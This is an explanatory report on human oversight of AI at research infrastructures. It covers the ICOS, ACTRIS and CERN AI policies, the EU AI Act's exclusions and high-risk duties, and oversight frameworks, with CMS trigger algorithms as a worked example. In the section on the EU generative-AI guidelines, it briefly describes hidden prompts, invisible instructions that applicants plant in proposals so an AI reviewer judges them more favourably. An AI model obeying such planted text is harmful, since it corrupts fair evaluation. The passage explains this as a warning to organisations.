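# Human oversight of AI in scientific research infrastructures: scope, risk thresholds and conditions of use set in advance

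## Research infrastructures, their uses of AI, and the duty to set limits in advance

A research infrastructure is a facility, network or service that many research groups share, usually because no single group could build or run it alone. Particle accelerators, telescopes and networks of measuring stations are typical examples. *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (Council of the European Union, 2009) also includes archives and computing services in its definition, and distinguishes "single-sited" infrastructures from "distributed" ones, which are organised networks of resources. Many of these facilities now use artificial intelligence (AI), and several require people to oversee every use of it. In May 2026 the European greenhouse-gas network ICOS went further by requiring its staff to decide beforehand what an AI system is for, how much failure they will accept and under which conditions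 anyone may use it, and then to check the system's output against those decisions.

### A network and a laboratory

ICOS, the Integrated Carbon Observation System, is a distributed research infrastructure. Its stations measure carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and other gases in the air, and the exchange of carbon between the atmosphere, the land and the sea. In 2015 it had 90 stations in eight countries. By 2025 it had close to 180 in sixteen, according to *ICOS 10 years* (ICOS, 2025). National institutes, universities and funding agencies operate and pay for the stations, rather than the central organisation, according to the ICOS website. Central laboratories supply calibration gases, and a data centre, the Carbon Portal, collects and distributes the results.

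Since 2015 ICOS has had the legal form of a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, or ERIC. The 2009 regulation created this form so that states could found and run an infrastructure together. The European Commission sets up a consortium on application, through a formal decision that makes it a legal person able to own property, sign contracts and go to court in every EU member state. Its main task must be to set up and run the infrastructure on a non-economic basis, and it must give European researchers effective access. By 2023 there were 26 ERICs with an average of 14 members each, according to a Commission report in the register of the Council of the European Union.

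An ERIC can be much smaller than the infrastructure it coordinates. The ICOS *Annual Report 2025* (ICOS, 2026) states that the consortium employed 24 people that year. Most of the people who handle ICOS measurements therefore work for other organisations, which matters for any rule about what "employees" must do.

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is by contrast one large site, with accelerators and detectors that thousands of visiting scientists use. It is not an ERIC. In its *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, which covers 2026 to 2030, CERN describes itself as a large-scale research infrastructure and says it is not subject to EU regulatory frameworks.

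### Four uses of AI and what a mistake costs in each

The first use is checking data and filling gaps in them. ICOS stations send raw measurements to processing centres, which turn them into provisional data every day and, after quality control, into final releases. Much of the checking is still manual. For some releases, the scientists responsible for each station go through the data and flag bad values themselves. Machine learning is more established in filling gaps. FLUXCOM-X, a dataset that the Carbon Portal distributes for outside researchers, combines measurements from flux towers with satellite data to estimate carbon exchange worldwide, including in places with no tower. It was the portal's most downloaded external product in 2024 and 2025.

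A mistake here produces a wrong record that other people build on. Satellite teams calibrate against ICOS measurements and modellers constrain their models with them, as ICOS told the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental body, in a statement of May 2026. Users downloaded ICOS provisional and final data more than 2.29 million times in 2025, although ICOS traced much of the rise in the second half of the year to addresses in the United States and suspects that AI companies were harvesting the data. CO2 levels are above 420 parts per million (ppm), and ICOS warns that even biases below 0.1 ppm, less than one part in four thousand of that level, lead to wrong estimates of where carbon comes from and where it goes. ICOS can repair a bad record because it archives the raw data and issues new releases, but this does not correct copies already downloaded or results already calculated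 from them.

The second use is selecting events in real time, where discarded events cannot be recovered. CMS, one of the large detectors at CERN, observes 40 million collisions a second, far more than anyone could store. A first filter, the Level-1 trigger, cuts this to 100,000 a second, or one in 400, and has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Most trigger rules select signatures that physicists already have in mind and would miss anything nobody thought of, so CMS added two machine-learning algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to detect unusual events of any kind.

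Both algorithms are based on the autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild them. CMS trains the networks on events recorded at random, nearly all of them ordinary. An event unlike the training data gets a high anomaly score, and the trigger keeps it if the score passes a decision threshold, the value at which a system's output sets off an action. Vami (2026) reported in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that the two algorithms selected more than four billion events in 2024. Events that only these algorithms selected made up less than one percent of the trigger's total rate.

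As Vami put it, "An event rejected online can never be recovered." The two algorithms work alongside the conventional rules, so a failure would seldom lose an event that physicists knew to look for, but it would lose the unusual events the algorithms are there to catch. Events arrive at 40 million a second, too fast for a person to step in. Physicists exercise judgement before the run, when they choose the training data and the threshold, and afterwards, when they study the events they kept. CMS found that well-known particles such as the Z boson stood out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected, which is a good sign that the selection makes physical sense, but physicists learn little from this about the events they threw away.

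A choice made before the run can also become outdated. In 2025 CMS changed how AXOL1TL calculates its score, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026). The old score was based on the network's compressed version of the event, while the new one is the error in rebuilding the event. A threshold chosen for the old score has no meaning for the new one, so someone has to set a new threshold.

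ICOS faces a similar problem at a slower pace. Some stations collect air in flasks for radiocarbon analysis, and a simulation of emissions from nuclear plants already indicates to the samplers whether a flask is worth keeping. The simulation is an atmospheric transport model, not AI, but a discarded flask, like a rejected collision, cannot be recovered.

The third use of AI is running instruments. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a synchrotron, an accelerator whose circulating electrons give off intense X-rays for many experiments at once. Knowledge of its subsystems is spread across many specialists, and operators often have to call one of them for unusual tasks. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) presents the Accelerator Assistant, a system for such tasks, as the first of its kind in a working synchrotron. It consists of several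 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps by themselves with tools such as instrument controls.

A wrong magnet setting or a mistuned radio-frequency parameter can cause a long shutdown, loss of the beam or broken hardware. According to the same paper, this would immediately affect dozens of experiments running at the time. The harm would then reach people who never chose to use the AI, some of whom may have waited months for their beam time.

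The last use is writing and coding with language models. In its *General principles for the use of AI at CERN*, CERN lists document drafting, translation and coding assistants among the everyday uses it expects. *Brilliance* (2026) introduces a more ambitious use, an agent that writes and runs simulation programs for accelerator physics. Its developers tested it on designing new synchrotrons and calibrating the model of an existing one.

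The typical harm is a false statement in a paper, either because the model invented a reference or because it wrote a program that calculates the wrong thing. The Data Analysis Core (2026) of the Paris Brain Institute lists fabricated results among the dangers of careless use in its AI policy. Correcting a false statement costs less than replacing a broken magnet, but the error is harder to detect because a plausible wrong number doesn't stop the machine.

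### The ICOS clause and its five duties

ICOS faced a mild form of this last problem in its annual report, when it tried to count the scientific articles that had come out of its work. The national networks had compiled a list by hand, and ICOS also ran a search with an AI tool, Dimensions.ai, which returned ten times as many. The ratio stayed about the same from year to year, so the tool was consistent, but that doesn't show which count is right. Part of the gap may come from the search terms, which included FLUXNET and SOCAT, the names of international data collections much broader than ICOS. ICOS had no agreed policy on AI tools, so it printed both numbers.

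The *Artificial Intelligence Policy for ICOS RI* (ICOS, 2026) filled this gap. It has the same approval date as the report, 19 May 2026. Three of its sentences cover oversight. The first reads: "Any use of AI should always be overseen by humans." The second requires employees to "define the intended scope, acceptable risk thresholds, and permitted conditions of use in advance", and the third requires outputs to be "reviewed for reliability and validity, and alignment with these predefined parameters". The policy builds on one from ACTRIS (2026), the sister network for aerosols, clouds and trace gases, which has a looser version of the same idea.

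Those three sentences contain five duties. ICOS does not define the terms, but a workable reading is this:

1. Oversee the use. People watch the AI system, judge what it does and correct or stop it where needed, and they have the knowledge and the power to do so.
2. Define the intended scope: the tasks, data and circumstances for which the use has approval.
3. Define acceptable risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how often or how badly the AI may fail before staff reject its output or stop using it.
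4. Define the permitted conditions of use, meaning who may use the system, with which data, tools and access rights, and with whose approval.
5. Review the outputs. Reviewers ask whether the system gives the same answer when they repeat the task under the same conditions (reliability), whether the answer is right about the thing it describes (validity), and whether the use stayed within the scope, thresholds and conditions.

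It matters whether a tolerance is set before or after the result is known. Once the tool had returned ten times the expected number of articles, choosing any tolerance would have meant deciding whether to accept that particular result. If ICOS had written down beforehand that it would use the AI count only to follow the trend, or that it would revise the search terms if the gap exceeded, say, 20 percent, it would have known what to do with the figure.

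The ICOS policy uses "should" in the sentence on oversight but "must" in those on defining limits and reviewing outputs, so on a strict reading the duty that sounds most basic is the weakest. "Any use" has no exception for trivial cases, so a station technician who has a language model translate an email is, taken literally, under all five duties. Elsewhere in the policy, ICOS asks staff to disclose AI use only where it materially affects outputs or decisions, but the oversight clause has no such limit. The phrase "employees within ICOS" cannot sensibly mean only the few people on the consortium's payroll, because the policy applies to everyone associated with ICOS. It is unclear whether the person using the tool, the station or a central office must define the limits.

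The larger gap is that the policy contains no numbers, no template for writing limits down and no method for choosing them. ICOS expected others to supply some of this through practical guidelines, which it wrote "should be made available for the staff" either by the organisation that hosts them or specifically for the ICOS facility. As of early October 2026 there is no sign that ICOS has published any, though host institutes may have their own rules. A delay of less than five months does not warrant much criticism, but for now a station scientist who wants to comply has to work out alone what risk threshold is acceptable for a data filter.

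A duty to review outputs means reading the text when the output is a drafted paragraph, but it is less clear what the duty requires when a program judges thousands of measurements. People could check every judgement, but then the program would save no work. If they check only some, somebody has to decide which ones.

### An invented station

The following example illustrates such choices with round numbers. The station is not an actual ICOS site, and the classifier and all the figures are also invented.

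The station delivers 10,000 hourly CO2 readings, a little under fourteen months of measurement. Of these, 200 are faulty, perhaps because of a leak in the air inlet, and 9,800 are sound. A machine-learning program called a classifier gives each reading a probability of being faulty. Staff have chosen a decision threshold, and the classifier flags every reading whose probability reaches it. A person examines the flagged readings and decides whether to keep or reject them. The rest go into the published record without human review.

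The classifier can miss a faulty reading, which then enters the record, or flag a sound one, which takes up some of the person's time. If it catches *c* of the 200 faulty readings and raises *f* false alarms, the person examines *c* + *f* readings, and 200 − *c* faulty ones enter the record. Lowering the threshold can add both correct flags and false alarms, but cannot remove any. At a threshold of zero, the person examines all 10,000 readings. If the threshold is higher than any reading's score, the person examines none and all 200 faulty readings enter the record, yet the classifier is still right about 98 percent of the readings. A high share of correct judgements therefore does not show that the check works.

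The example gives the number of faulty readings, but people at a real station would have to estimate it, and their estimate could be wrong.

If each of the 200 faulty hourly readings is 5 ppm too high, the average over all 10,000 readings from the fourteen months rises by 200 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.1 ppm. ICOS warns that even smaller biases distort the estimates of sources and sinks.

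## What the policies and the law require

EU law does not limit how many faulty readings the staff of such a station may let into the record. If a limit exists, the staff have set it themselves because their infrastructure asks them to. The law does require such limits for some other AI systems, and the institute that runs the station may well use such a system, for instance to sort job applications.

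### One sentence, two policies

The ICOS AI policy builds on the ACTRIS policy, but ICOS approved it three weeks before the ACTRIS General Assembly approved its own on 9 June 2026, so ICOS presumably worked from a draft. Both policies contain the same sentence requiring human oversight of any use of AI, but they differ in what they add to it.

Under the ACTRIS policy, staff who use AI should check that its output is reliable and valid "within a defined range of acceptability" and under pre-defined conditions of use. The policy does not specify who defines the range or require it to be set beforehand, so a scientist could choose a range that seems reasonable after seeing the output and still comply. ICOS closed this gap by splitting the sentence in two, so that employees must first define the limits and then review the output against them. ICOS also added the intended scope, which ACTRIS does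 not mention.

A range of acceptability also differs in kind from the risk threshold that ICOS put in its place. Suppose staff at the invented station accept any CO2 value between 380 and 500 ppm. If a leak pushes a reading from 425 to 430 ppm, the reading is still well inside that range, and all 200 of the faulty readings probably are too. A risk threshold limits how often the classifier may miss a faulty reading, so each of the 200 that it misses counts toward that limit. The drawback of a risk threshold is that staff need a set of readings whose faults they already know, whereas a range check needs only the value itself. ACTRIS does not define its phrase and may have meant something broader, such as a range of error rates.

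ACTRIS is stricter than ICOS on two other points. First, it describes AI as a tool to help with work and "not the final deciding mechanism", a phrase that ICOS left out. The classifier at the invented station would be hard to reconcile with this rule, because nobody sees the readings it does not flag before they enter the record, so the classifier arguably makes the final decision about them. An ACTRIS station could perhaps comply by having a scientist approve the dataset as a whole. Second, ACTRIS expects its Central Facilities, the units that serve the whole network, to report the risks of AI regularly to a committee of the infrastructure, whereas ICOS only asks each organisation to consider such risks in its own risk plans.

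### CERN's stronger wording

At CERN the use of AI "must always remain under human control", and its functioning and outputs must be "consistently and critically assessed and validated by a human". These principles apply to CERN's personnel and to anyone who uses its computing facilities, including visiting physicists employed by other institutions. They also apply to every AI technology, from the trigger networks at CMS to a chatbot that drafts minutes.

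The rule is best read as requiring people to validate the algorithm as a whole, not each decision. A literal reading would make the CMS trigger impossible to run, because nobody can validate its decisions one at a time. CERN is very unlikely to have intended that, since it lists anomaly detection among the uses it wants to promote. However, CERN does not ask people to write down beforehand which test result would count as a failure. Under its principles, a physicist can choose the pass mark after seeing the result, which the ICOS clause forbids.

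CERN is more specific about AI in safety-critical and mission-critical systems, where a failure can hurt people or stop the laboratory. Its strategic framework requires strict validation, human oversight and "clearly defined escalation and failure modes" for these systems. Before engineers switch a system on, they have to decide whom the operator calls when it goes wrong and what state the machine goes into when it fails. This comes close to asking for limits in advance. CERN leaves most other choices to its departments, experiments and services, and accepts contained failures in exploratory work.

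### Guidelines for researchers who use generative AI

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover a broader group of scientists. Countries and research organisations wrote them together in the forum of the European Research Area, the EU's framework for coordinating research policy. The Commission published the third version on 8 May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and readers may adapt them to their own situation.

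They concern only generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, code, images or other content. They clearly cover the use of language models for writing and coding, and probably cover the language-model agents that help run a synchrotron. They do not cover a classifier that flags faulty CO2 readings, because it sorts existing data, or the anomaly-detection algorithms at CMS.

The guidelines make researchers accountable for whatever they produce with AI. An AI system cannot be an author, since authorship implies responsibility. Researchers have to check that cited papers exist and that the AI's summaries of them are correct. They should also take into account that a generative system can give different output for the same input, and aim for results that others can reproduce. This resembles the reliability check in the ICOS policy, although the guidelines use "reliability" for the quality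 of research in general. The guidelines don't ask researchers to set an error limit before starting.

They do distinguish between important and trivial uses. Researchers should disclose which tools they have used "substantially", which can include interpreting data, reviewing the literature or developing hypotheses, but not help with editing. This seems more realistic than the oversight clauses of ICOS and ACTRIS, which cover even a translated email.

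The guidance recommends that researchers refrain from using generative AI substantially when they review papers or evaluate research proposals, which matters particularly to facilities where scientists compete for time on an instrument. A reviewer may look up background information with a chatbot but should not have it draft the assessment. The European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* lists a warning to organisations about hidden prompts among the additions in the third version. A hidden prompt is an instruction that an applicant conceals in a document, for example as invisible text, so that an AI system reading it will judge the proposal more favourably. The risk is much lower when a committee reads the proposals itself.

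### Which research systems the AI Act excludes

Research bodies wrote or helped to write all of these texts, whereas the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legislation. The Act divides duties between two main roles. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. An institute that builds a tool for its own use can be both.

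The AI Act has two exclusions that protect research, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both remain after the amendments of July 2026. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they were both developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose".

The classifier at the invented station meets the condition if its developers built it to clean research data and the station uses it for nothing else. If the institute later offered the classifier to companies that look for gas leaks at industrial plants, research would no longer be its sole purpose.

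A general chatbot does not meet the condition, even when a scientist uses it only for science, because its developer built it for anyone who might want it. The legislators made this point in recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 25* explains that the exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, but that the Act still covers "any other AI system" that people may use for research.

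It is less clear whether the Act applies to an agent that a research group builds on a commercial language model. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act define a model as becoming a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A group that adds simulation tools and instructions for designing accelerators has arguably developed a new system specifically for research, which Article 2(6) would exclude. The Act would still cover the underlying language model and place separate duties on the company that supplies it.

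It is also unclear whether the exclusion in Article 2(6) covers commercial software made only for laboratories. The article mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, which means making it available commercially in the EU for the first time. A product on general sale therefore arguably falls outside the exclusion. But the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system directly to its first user, which a seller of laboratory software also does, so the exclusion could cover such a product.

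Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system from the Act until someone places the system on the market or puts it into service, whatever the purpose of the work. Companies can rely on this exemption too, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Suppose an institute develops a program that ranks job applicants. Training the program on old applications and comparing its rankings with past decisions would be development work under Article 2(8). Trying it on people who have applied for a vacant post would very probably be a real-world test, and Article 2(6) would not exempt it either, because hiring is not research.

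### Why most research uses are not high-risk

The Act often has little effect on scientists whose AI systems fall under it. The Commission explains in the same answers that the Act sorts AI systems into four classes. It prohibits some practices, regulates high-risk systems in detail, requires transparency for certain others, and imposes no obligations on the rest. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85 percent of systems would be in this last group, but that forecast is old and not specific to research.

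A chatbot belongs to the transparency class. Its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. Neither rule requires a scientist to check a translation or test generated code. Under the prohibitions, an employer may not use AI to detect its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, so a laboratory would need one of those reasons to monitor the mood of its control-room staff this way.

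A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be part of a product covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, or it may have one of the uses that Annex III lists in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. Annex III does not list cleaning measurements, selecting collisions or drafting papers.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A bias of 0.1 ppm in a CO2 record can mislead climate research for years, but it doesn't directly injure anyone or violate anyone's rights. The Act therefore regulates AI used in hiring much more strictly than AI used to process CO2 measurements.

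AI systems used in accelerators are closer to counting as high-risk. Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. An AI system that shuts off a beam to protect staff has a safety function, and one that sets magnets might qualify because a wrong setting can wreck equipment. Even then, the system can be high-risk under Annex I only if the component belongs to a product covered by the legislation listed there. That legislation determines whether a one-off scientific machine is such a product, and an operator in the EU would need legal advice before assuming that it is not.

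### What the Act demands of a hiring tool

When research institutes hire people, they are in the same position as any other employer. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26*, a guide from a compliance-software company, lists CV screening among the employment uses in Annex III. If the institute that operates the invented station buys a program to rank applicants for a technician's post, the institute and the company that sells the program must meet different duties.

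The seller's duties begin with risk management. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to identify the risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose (Article 9(8)). A metric is a quantity the provider measures, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on how likely a given error may be. For example, the provider might measure how often the program ranks a well-qualified applicant too low for an interview, and set a limit of 5 percent. If the program did so with 30 of 400 well-qualified applicants in a test, or 7.5 percent, it would fail. These figures are invented. Article 9 contains none, so the provider has to choose its own and justify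 them as appropriate.

Article 9(8) is the closest the law comes to the ICOS clause. Both require people to set a limit before they see the result, and neither specifies what it should be. Article 9(8) puts this duty on the provider, who knows how the system works and can test it on a large scale, whereas the ICOS clause puts it on employees, who may have bought the system and be unable to examine how it works. A station scientist using a commercial chatbot would have to set an error limit for a task on which the manufacturer may never have measured errors.

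The provider must also design the program so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A recruiter using the hiring program must therefore be able to see why a candidate ranked low and invite that candidate anyway. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

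The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the institute's duties as the user of the program. The institute must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. Assigning oversight to a junior assistant who is not allowed to overrule the ranking would therefore not satisfy the law. The institute must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the program, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a system. If it has reason to think that the program poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

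An institute that developed the ranking program itself and used it under its own name would also be its provider. It would have to meet a provider's duties on testing and design as well as a user's duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them shortly before. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The current dates are in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

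| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First set of prohibitions; general provisions, including AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency rules, with a delay for some older systems that generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

An institute that lets a program rank its applicants without supervision in October 2026 does not yet breach Article 26 of the AI Act. But EU data protection law, which the Act leaves in force, already applies to the applicants' personal data.

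### Why CERN is a special case

CERN would not regard itself as bound by any of these articles if it bought the same hiring program, because it considers itself outside EU regulation. The reason, which it gives in its explanation of data protection, is that it is an intergovernmental organisation with privileges and immunities under international law.

CERN has to rely on this status because the AI Act has no general exemption for international organisations. Article 2(4) exempts them only when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation and provide adequate safeguards. CERN's status does not extend to everyone who works with it. A university in the EU that analyses CMS data on its own computers is an ordinary deployer under the Act, although Article 2(6) would exclude most of its specialised software.

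CERN has its own internal rules for data protection and AI. It says that it processes personal data solely under its own legislation, and that this framework follows principles established in its member states and the EU. Its general principles for AI would still require a recruiter at CERN to assess and validate the program's ranking.

### What happens after a breach

Under the AI Act, national authorities can investigate AI systems, and member states must provide for penalties of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. A percentage of turnover suits a company better than a publicly funded institute. Authorities have been able to enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules since 2 August 2026, and will be able to enforce Article 26 in recruitment cases from December 2027.

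A station scientist who filters CO2 data without first setting a risk threshold breaches only the ICOS policy, and ICOS has attached no penalty to this. It asks people to report "any risks and problems" with AI to its Director General, who can take them to the Ethical Advisory Board or the General Assembly for discussion. ACTRIS has the same procedure. A missing threshold that has caused no visible problem might never reach the Director General. Even if it did, ICOS could not discipline station staff whom other organisations employ. ICOS decides what it publishes through the Carbon Portal, so it could in principle withhold data from a filter without defined limits, but it has not written this into the policy.

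CERN is in a stronger position to enforce its principles because it employs its personnel and controls access to its computers. The principles use "shall" and "must" and tie the use of AI to CERN's internal legal framework and Code of Conduct. They do not name a penalty either, but CERN could presumably treat a serious violation like any other breach of its internal rules.

The European guidelines are not legally binding, but other rules can give them force. The guidelines advise funding organisations to have applicants declare substantial use of generative AI, and a funder that makes this a condition of its grants can act on a false declaration. Publishing fabricated data from a language model is more serious, because fabrication violates research integrity whatever tool produced the data.

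Some acts breach both a policy and a law. A staff member who pastes applicants' CVs into an external chatbot violates the ban on sharing non-public information in both the ICOS and ACTRIS policies. This may also violate EU data protection law, which has applied for years and is not affected by the postponement of the high-risk rules.

ACTRIS also wants a risk management system "in full compliance with the regulation" whenever anyone in its network develops or tests a high-risk system. That regulation, the AI Act, does not apply to most development and testing before a system goes into service. ACTRIS may have meant only that its members should obey the law where it applies, in which case the rule adds no new duty. If it meant that they should also follow Article 9 during development, it has voluntarily taken on a duty from which the Act exempts research.

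## Human oversight: who oversees, when, and with what power

ICOS, ACTRIS and CERN all require people to oversee AI, but none specifies how closely. At the hypothetical station, a scientist could confirm every flag the classifier raises, look at a weekly chart of how many it raised, or decide each January whether to keep using it. Each could count as oversight, but they take very different amounts of work and catch different errors.

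### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A human *in the loop* takes part in every decision, and nothing happens until they have approved or corrected the system's output. A human *on the loop* monitors the system while it runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *in command* decides whether and when to use the system, and may never see any of its outputs.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes these terms from EU guidelines of 2019. Its example of a person in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, but that role is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. The terms are more useful if "in command" covers only the decision about use. The paper puts a person in the loop where an error could do moderate or serious harm, and on the loop where the risk is low. This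 works as long as a person has time to be in the loop.

One system can combine modes of oversight. The station's classifier has a person in the loop for the readings it flags and, at best, on the loop for the rest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful way to divide the work. People first set a minimum probability, and the machine then proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least that probability. If the set holds a single answer, the machine goes ahead with it, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them.

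The three modes also leave out when the person acts. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made this point at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, as reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. People can intervene while the system runs or inspect its output later, and they can look at every output or only at samples. Design decisions support both intervention and inspection. She noted that the EU's AI Act has a narrower concept of oversight, which covers only oversight during use.

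### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues assume that human oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do so.

The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to change something that matters about the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch, or press a stop button that doesn't work, lacks this power. If the classifier runs at a distant processing centre, a station scientist who notices it failing has causal power only if the centre acts on the scientist's request.

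*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the risk, and how to reduce it, to act. The knowledge need not be perfect, but a scientist who sees only the readings the classifier flagged cannot find out about the faulty ones it missed.

An overseer with *self-control* can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An overseer's attention might also drift after fourteen months of confirming flags that are nearly always right.

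Finally, the overseer needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A doctoral student who needs the dataset by Friday has a reason to approve readings without checking them. An organisation has the least control over this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study drawing on workshops and job design research, suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but adds that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions.

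The words "sufficient" and "suitable" in these definitions are open to interpretation. Two scientists could disagree about whether a monthly chart gives the overseer sufficient knowledge, and the four conditions would not settle the matter. A risk threshold would help by making clearer what the knowledge has to be sufficient for. If the station has decided that the classifier may miss at most one faulty reading in ten, the overseer knows enough when they would notice the classifier missing two in ten.

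### Two later accounts

The Dagstuhl report adopts the same four conditions in its summary, although the talk that introduced them there lists only three because it combines self-control with causal power. The report defines oversight as monitoring tasks that AI supports and intervening in them, "typically at runtime".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper that grew out of the seminar, turns the conditions into practical questions. The monitoring questions are whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant signals in it and interpret those signals correctly. The intervention questions are whether overseers are able to act and whether a workable action exists in the situation.

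Gaube and colleagues' larger change is to spread oversight over several layers. In the real-time layer, people halt or override individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain it, redesign it or change how others use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts. A person can have a role in more than one layer, and the person using the system can also be its overseer.

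Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may also monitor the system's performance or make engineering decisions, but they write that "these tasks are not themselves part of human oversight". Gaube and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a developer exercises oversight by watching for drift (a change over time that makes earlier tests unrepresentative) and then retraining the model. This definition suits research infrastructures better because many of their errors, such as a bias of 0.1 ppm in a series of readings, only become visible in aggregate.

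The wider definition could leave the rule with no effect, because if all maintenance counts as oversight, every program with a competent engineer already complies. Gaube and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign people to the role and train them for it.

The three publications' agreement on the four conditions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be, because Markus Langer is an author of the 2024 paper and the 2026 framework and an editor of the seminar report. The conditions come from conceptual argument, and the framework's trial applications were in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not in research infrastructures.

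### Accountability, disclosure and interlocks

An accountable person has to answer for the result but need not have watched the system. The director of an institute can be accountable for a dataset without ever having looked at the classifier. The opposite arrangement is worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which people near an opaque AI system take the blame for its failures. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. If an institute names a technician as responsible but withholds the means to change anything, the technician can be blamed for failures but cannot oversee the system effectively.

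Disclosure informs other people that someone used AI. If a data release notes that a classifier helped with quality control, users can be more careful, but the note doesn't remove faulty readings. ICOS treats disclosure and oversight as separate duties, so a station can comply with one and neglect the other.

An interlock is a hardware or low-level software barrier that blocks unsafe commands, whoever sends them. One that limits the current in an accelerator magnet would block an excessive value from either an AI agent or a tired operator. It works at any hour and much faster than a person. However, it blocks only what its engineers anticipated, and a setting within the permitted range can still ruin an experiment. People therefore have to judge the commands that an interlock lets through, either by approving them beforehand or by reviewing the results afterwards.

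### How AXOL1TL scores a collision

The Level-1 trigger at CMS is the hardest case for a rule that people must always oversee AI. It has to decide whether to keep the data from each of ten million collisions in the quarter of a second that a person might need to react to a warning light.

AXOL1TL, one of the two anomaly-detection algorithms in this trigger, receives a short list of objects from each collision, produced by faster electronics, instead of the full detector data. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) specifies that the list holds up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons and four muons, plus the missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can mean an invisible particle has escaped. Each object's momentum and direction take up at most three numbers, so the network receives no more than 57 numbers per collision.

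The network is a variational autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into eight bell curves, each with a mean and a width, and its second half tries to rebuild the input from them. During training, the developers penalise two things: errors in the rebuilt event, and bell curves that stray from a standard one with a mean of zero. Because nearly all training events are ordinary, ordinary events should end up with means close to zero. The version that CMS used in 2024 calculated its anomaly score from the eight means μ₁ to μ₈:

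score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

As an example with invented values, an event with a mean of 0.5 in all eight places scores 8 × 0.25 = 2, and an event with a mean of 2 in all eight scores 32. Computing the score requires only the encoder, so CMS left the second half of the network out of the trigger hardware, which halves both the network's size and the delay.

The AXOL1TL and CICADA algorithms take 50 to 80 nanoseconds to score an event, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). A new collision arrives every 25 nanoseconds, so the chips must start on each event before finishing the previous one.

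### How a fixed rate sets the cut

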